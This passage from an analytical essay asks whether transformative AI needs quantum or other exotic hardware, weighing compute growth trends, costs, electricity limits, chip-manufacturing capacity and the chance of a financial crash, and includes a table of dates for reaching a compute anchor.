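A more practical argument for new hardware is that ordinary chips may become too expensive or use too much power before AI is transformative. The science writer Marcus Chown makes this argument in *AI and Quantum Computers* (2026), his notes on a talk to a law firm. He contrasts the brain's 20 watts with data centres that use megawatts or gigawatts, and argues that a technology is probably at a dead end if it needs exponentially more computing power for each small improvement. He has high hopes for combining AI with quantum computers.

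A gigawatt would run 50 million brains, but this comparison counts less against AI than it seems to, because developers train a model once and can then copy it. If a gigawatt data centre trained a model for three months and 100 million people used it, training would take about 22 kilowatt-hours per user, which costs a few dollars. Chown is right that steady improvement has required rapidly growing amounts of computing. Whether that makes AI a dead end depends on how long the growth can continue and how much each improvement is worth.

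Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (Heffernan, *The 2030 Compute Landscape*). The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

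Some of the causes of this growth won't last. The world's AI computing capacity has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that developers had a head start because factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. Once AI takes most of the factories' output, growth will depend more on building new ones. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year.

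Money may limit growth in computing even sooner. Wiblin put spending on AI data centres and equipment at about $600 billion in 2026. According to the Epoch figures that Heffernan cites, a dollar has bought 49% more computing each year since 2023. If developers keep buying 2.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, their spending will have to grow by almost 70% a year, reaching nearly $5 trillion in 2030, a few per cent of the world's output. Investors would pay that only if AI were already earning enormous sums.

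Electricity is the other constraint. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved by about 34% a year, so increasing their computing power 2.5-fold each year nearly doubles their electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 20 million AI chips and is on course for 200 million by the end of 2028, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. If each chip needs a kilowatt, including cooling, 200 million would use 200 gigawatts, or about two-fifths of average electricity use in the United States.

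Power companies may not be able to supply that in time. Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to more than double by the end of the decade, but a doubling would probably fall well short of what 200 million chips need. The experts interviewed for the article worried about getting reliable power to particular places quickly enough, because companies can build data centres faster than utilities can expand the grid. They did not expect the world to run out of energy.

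So growth in computing will probably slow within several years, but progress need not stop. The next table shows when developers would reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor under different assumptions, starting from the equivalent of 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. The slower rate for computing, 1.7-fold a year, combines the 20% growth in chip-making machines with Epoch AI's estimate that chips become about 1.4 times as fast each year. The slower rate for algorithms is the one Cotra assumed in 2020.

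| Yearly growth in training computing | Yearly gain from algorithms | Year the anchor is reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 2031 |
| 1.7 times | 3 times | 2034 |
| None | 3 times | 2037 |
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 2041 |
| None | 1.3 times | 2073 |

These dates are not forecasts of transformative AI. The anchor could be wrong, and a halt in computing growth would probably slow algorithms too, because researchers need computing power to test new ones. But even the last row, which assumes the largest training runs never grow again, reaches the anchor this century. Limits on ordinary chips would make new hardware necessary only if the real requirement were far above that anchor or better algorithms also stopped appearing.

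METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing and data that could hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the study.

A financial crash could also interrupt progress. Satariano and colleagues note that booms in railways, electricity and the internet all led to downturns when companies built too much. A crash would probably delay AI by years rather than end it. Wiblin reports that customers still use many AI chips at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture, so the machines would remain usable even if their owners went bankrupt. Funding for quantum and other unusual computers might also disappear in a crash.

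If electricity became the main limit, chips that use less of it would help more than quantum computers, which offer no known speedup for most of the work that AI systems do. A tenfold gain in efficiency from analog or optical chips would equal about eight years of improvement in AI supercomputers at the current rate. That could make transformative AI arrive sooner or cost less. Such a gain would be essential only if ordinary chips and algorithms both stopped improving before AI became transformative.

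Governments or companies could also choose to stop. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not from Nvidia's Jensen Huang or President Trump. Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they think companies don't yet know how to make such powerful systems safe, a problem that new kinds of computer wouldn't solve.

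### AI that helps to build exotic hardware

Exotic computers may be a result of advanced AI rather than a requirement for it. Karnofsky suggests that even AI that cannot yet automate all of science could help researchers make computing cheaper and more efficient, and so bring more capable AI closer. The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was a small step of this kind for quantum computing.

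AI could help engineers find better error-correcting codes, choose materials for qubits or lay out analog circuits. Ordinary computers can check many of those designs, which makes these tasks well suited to current AI training methods. Building the machines would still take time, because engineers have to make the chips, cool them and find out which parts fail, and a factory for a new kind of chip can take years to build.

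If a faithful model of a brain did need a large quantum computer, AI on ordinary chips might help design that computer, along with the microscopes and software for scanning the brain. The no-cloning theorem would still limit what could be copied from a brain, however capable the AI.
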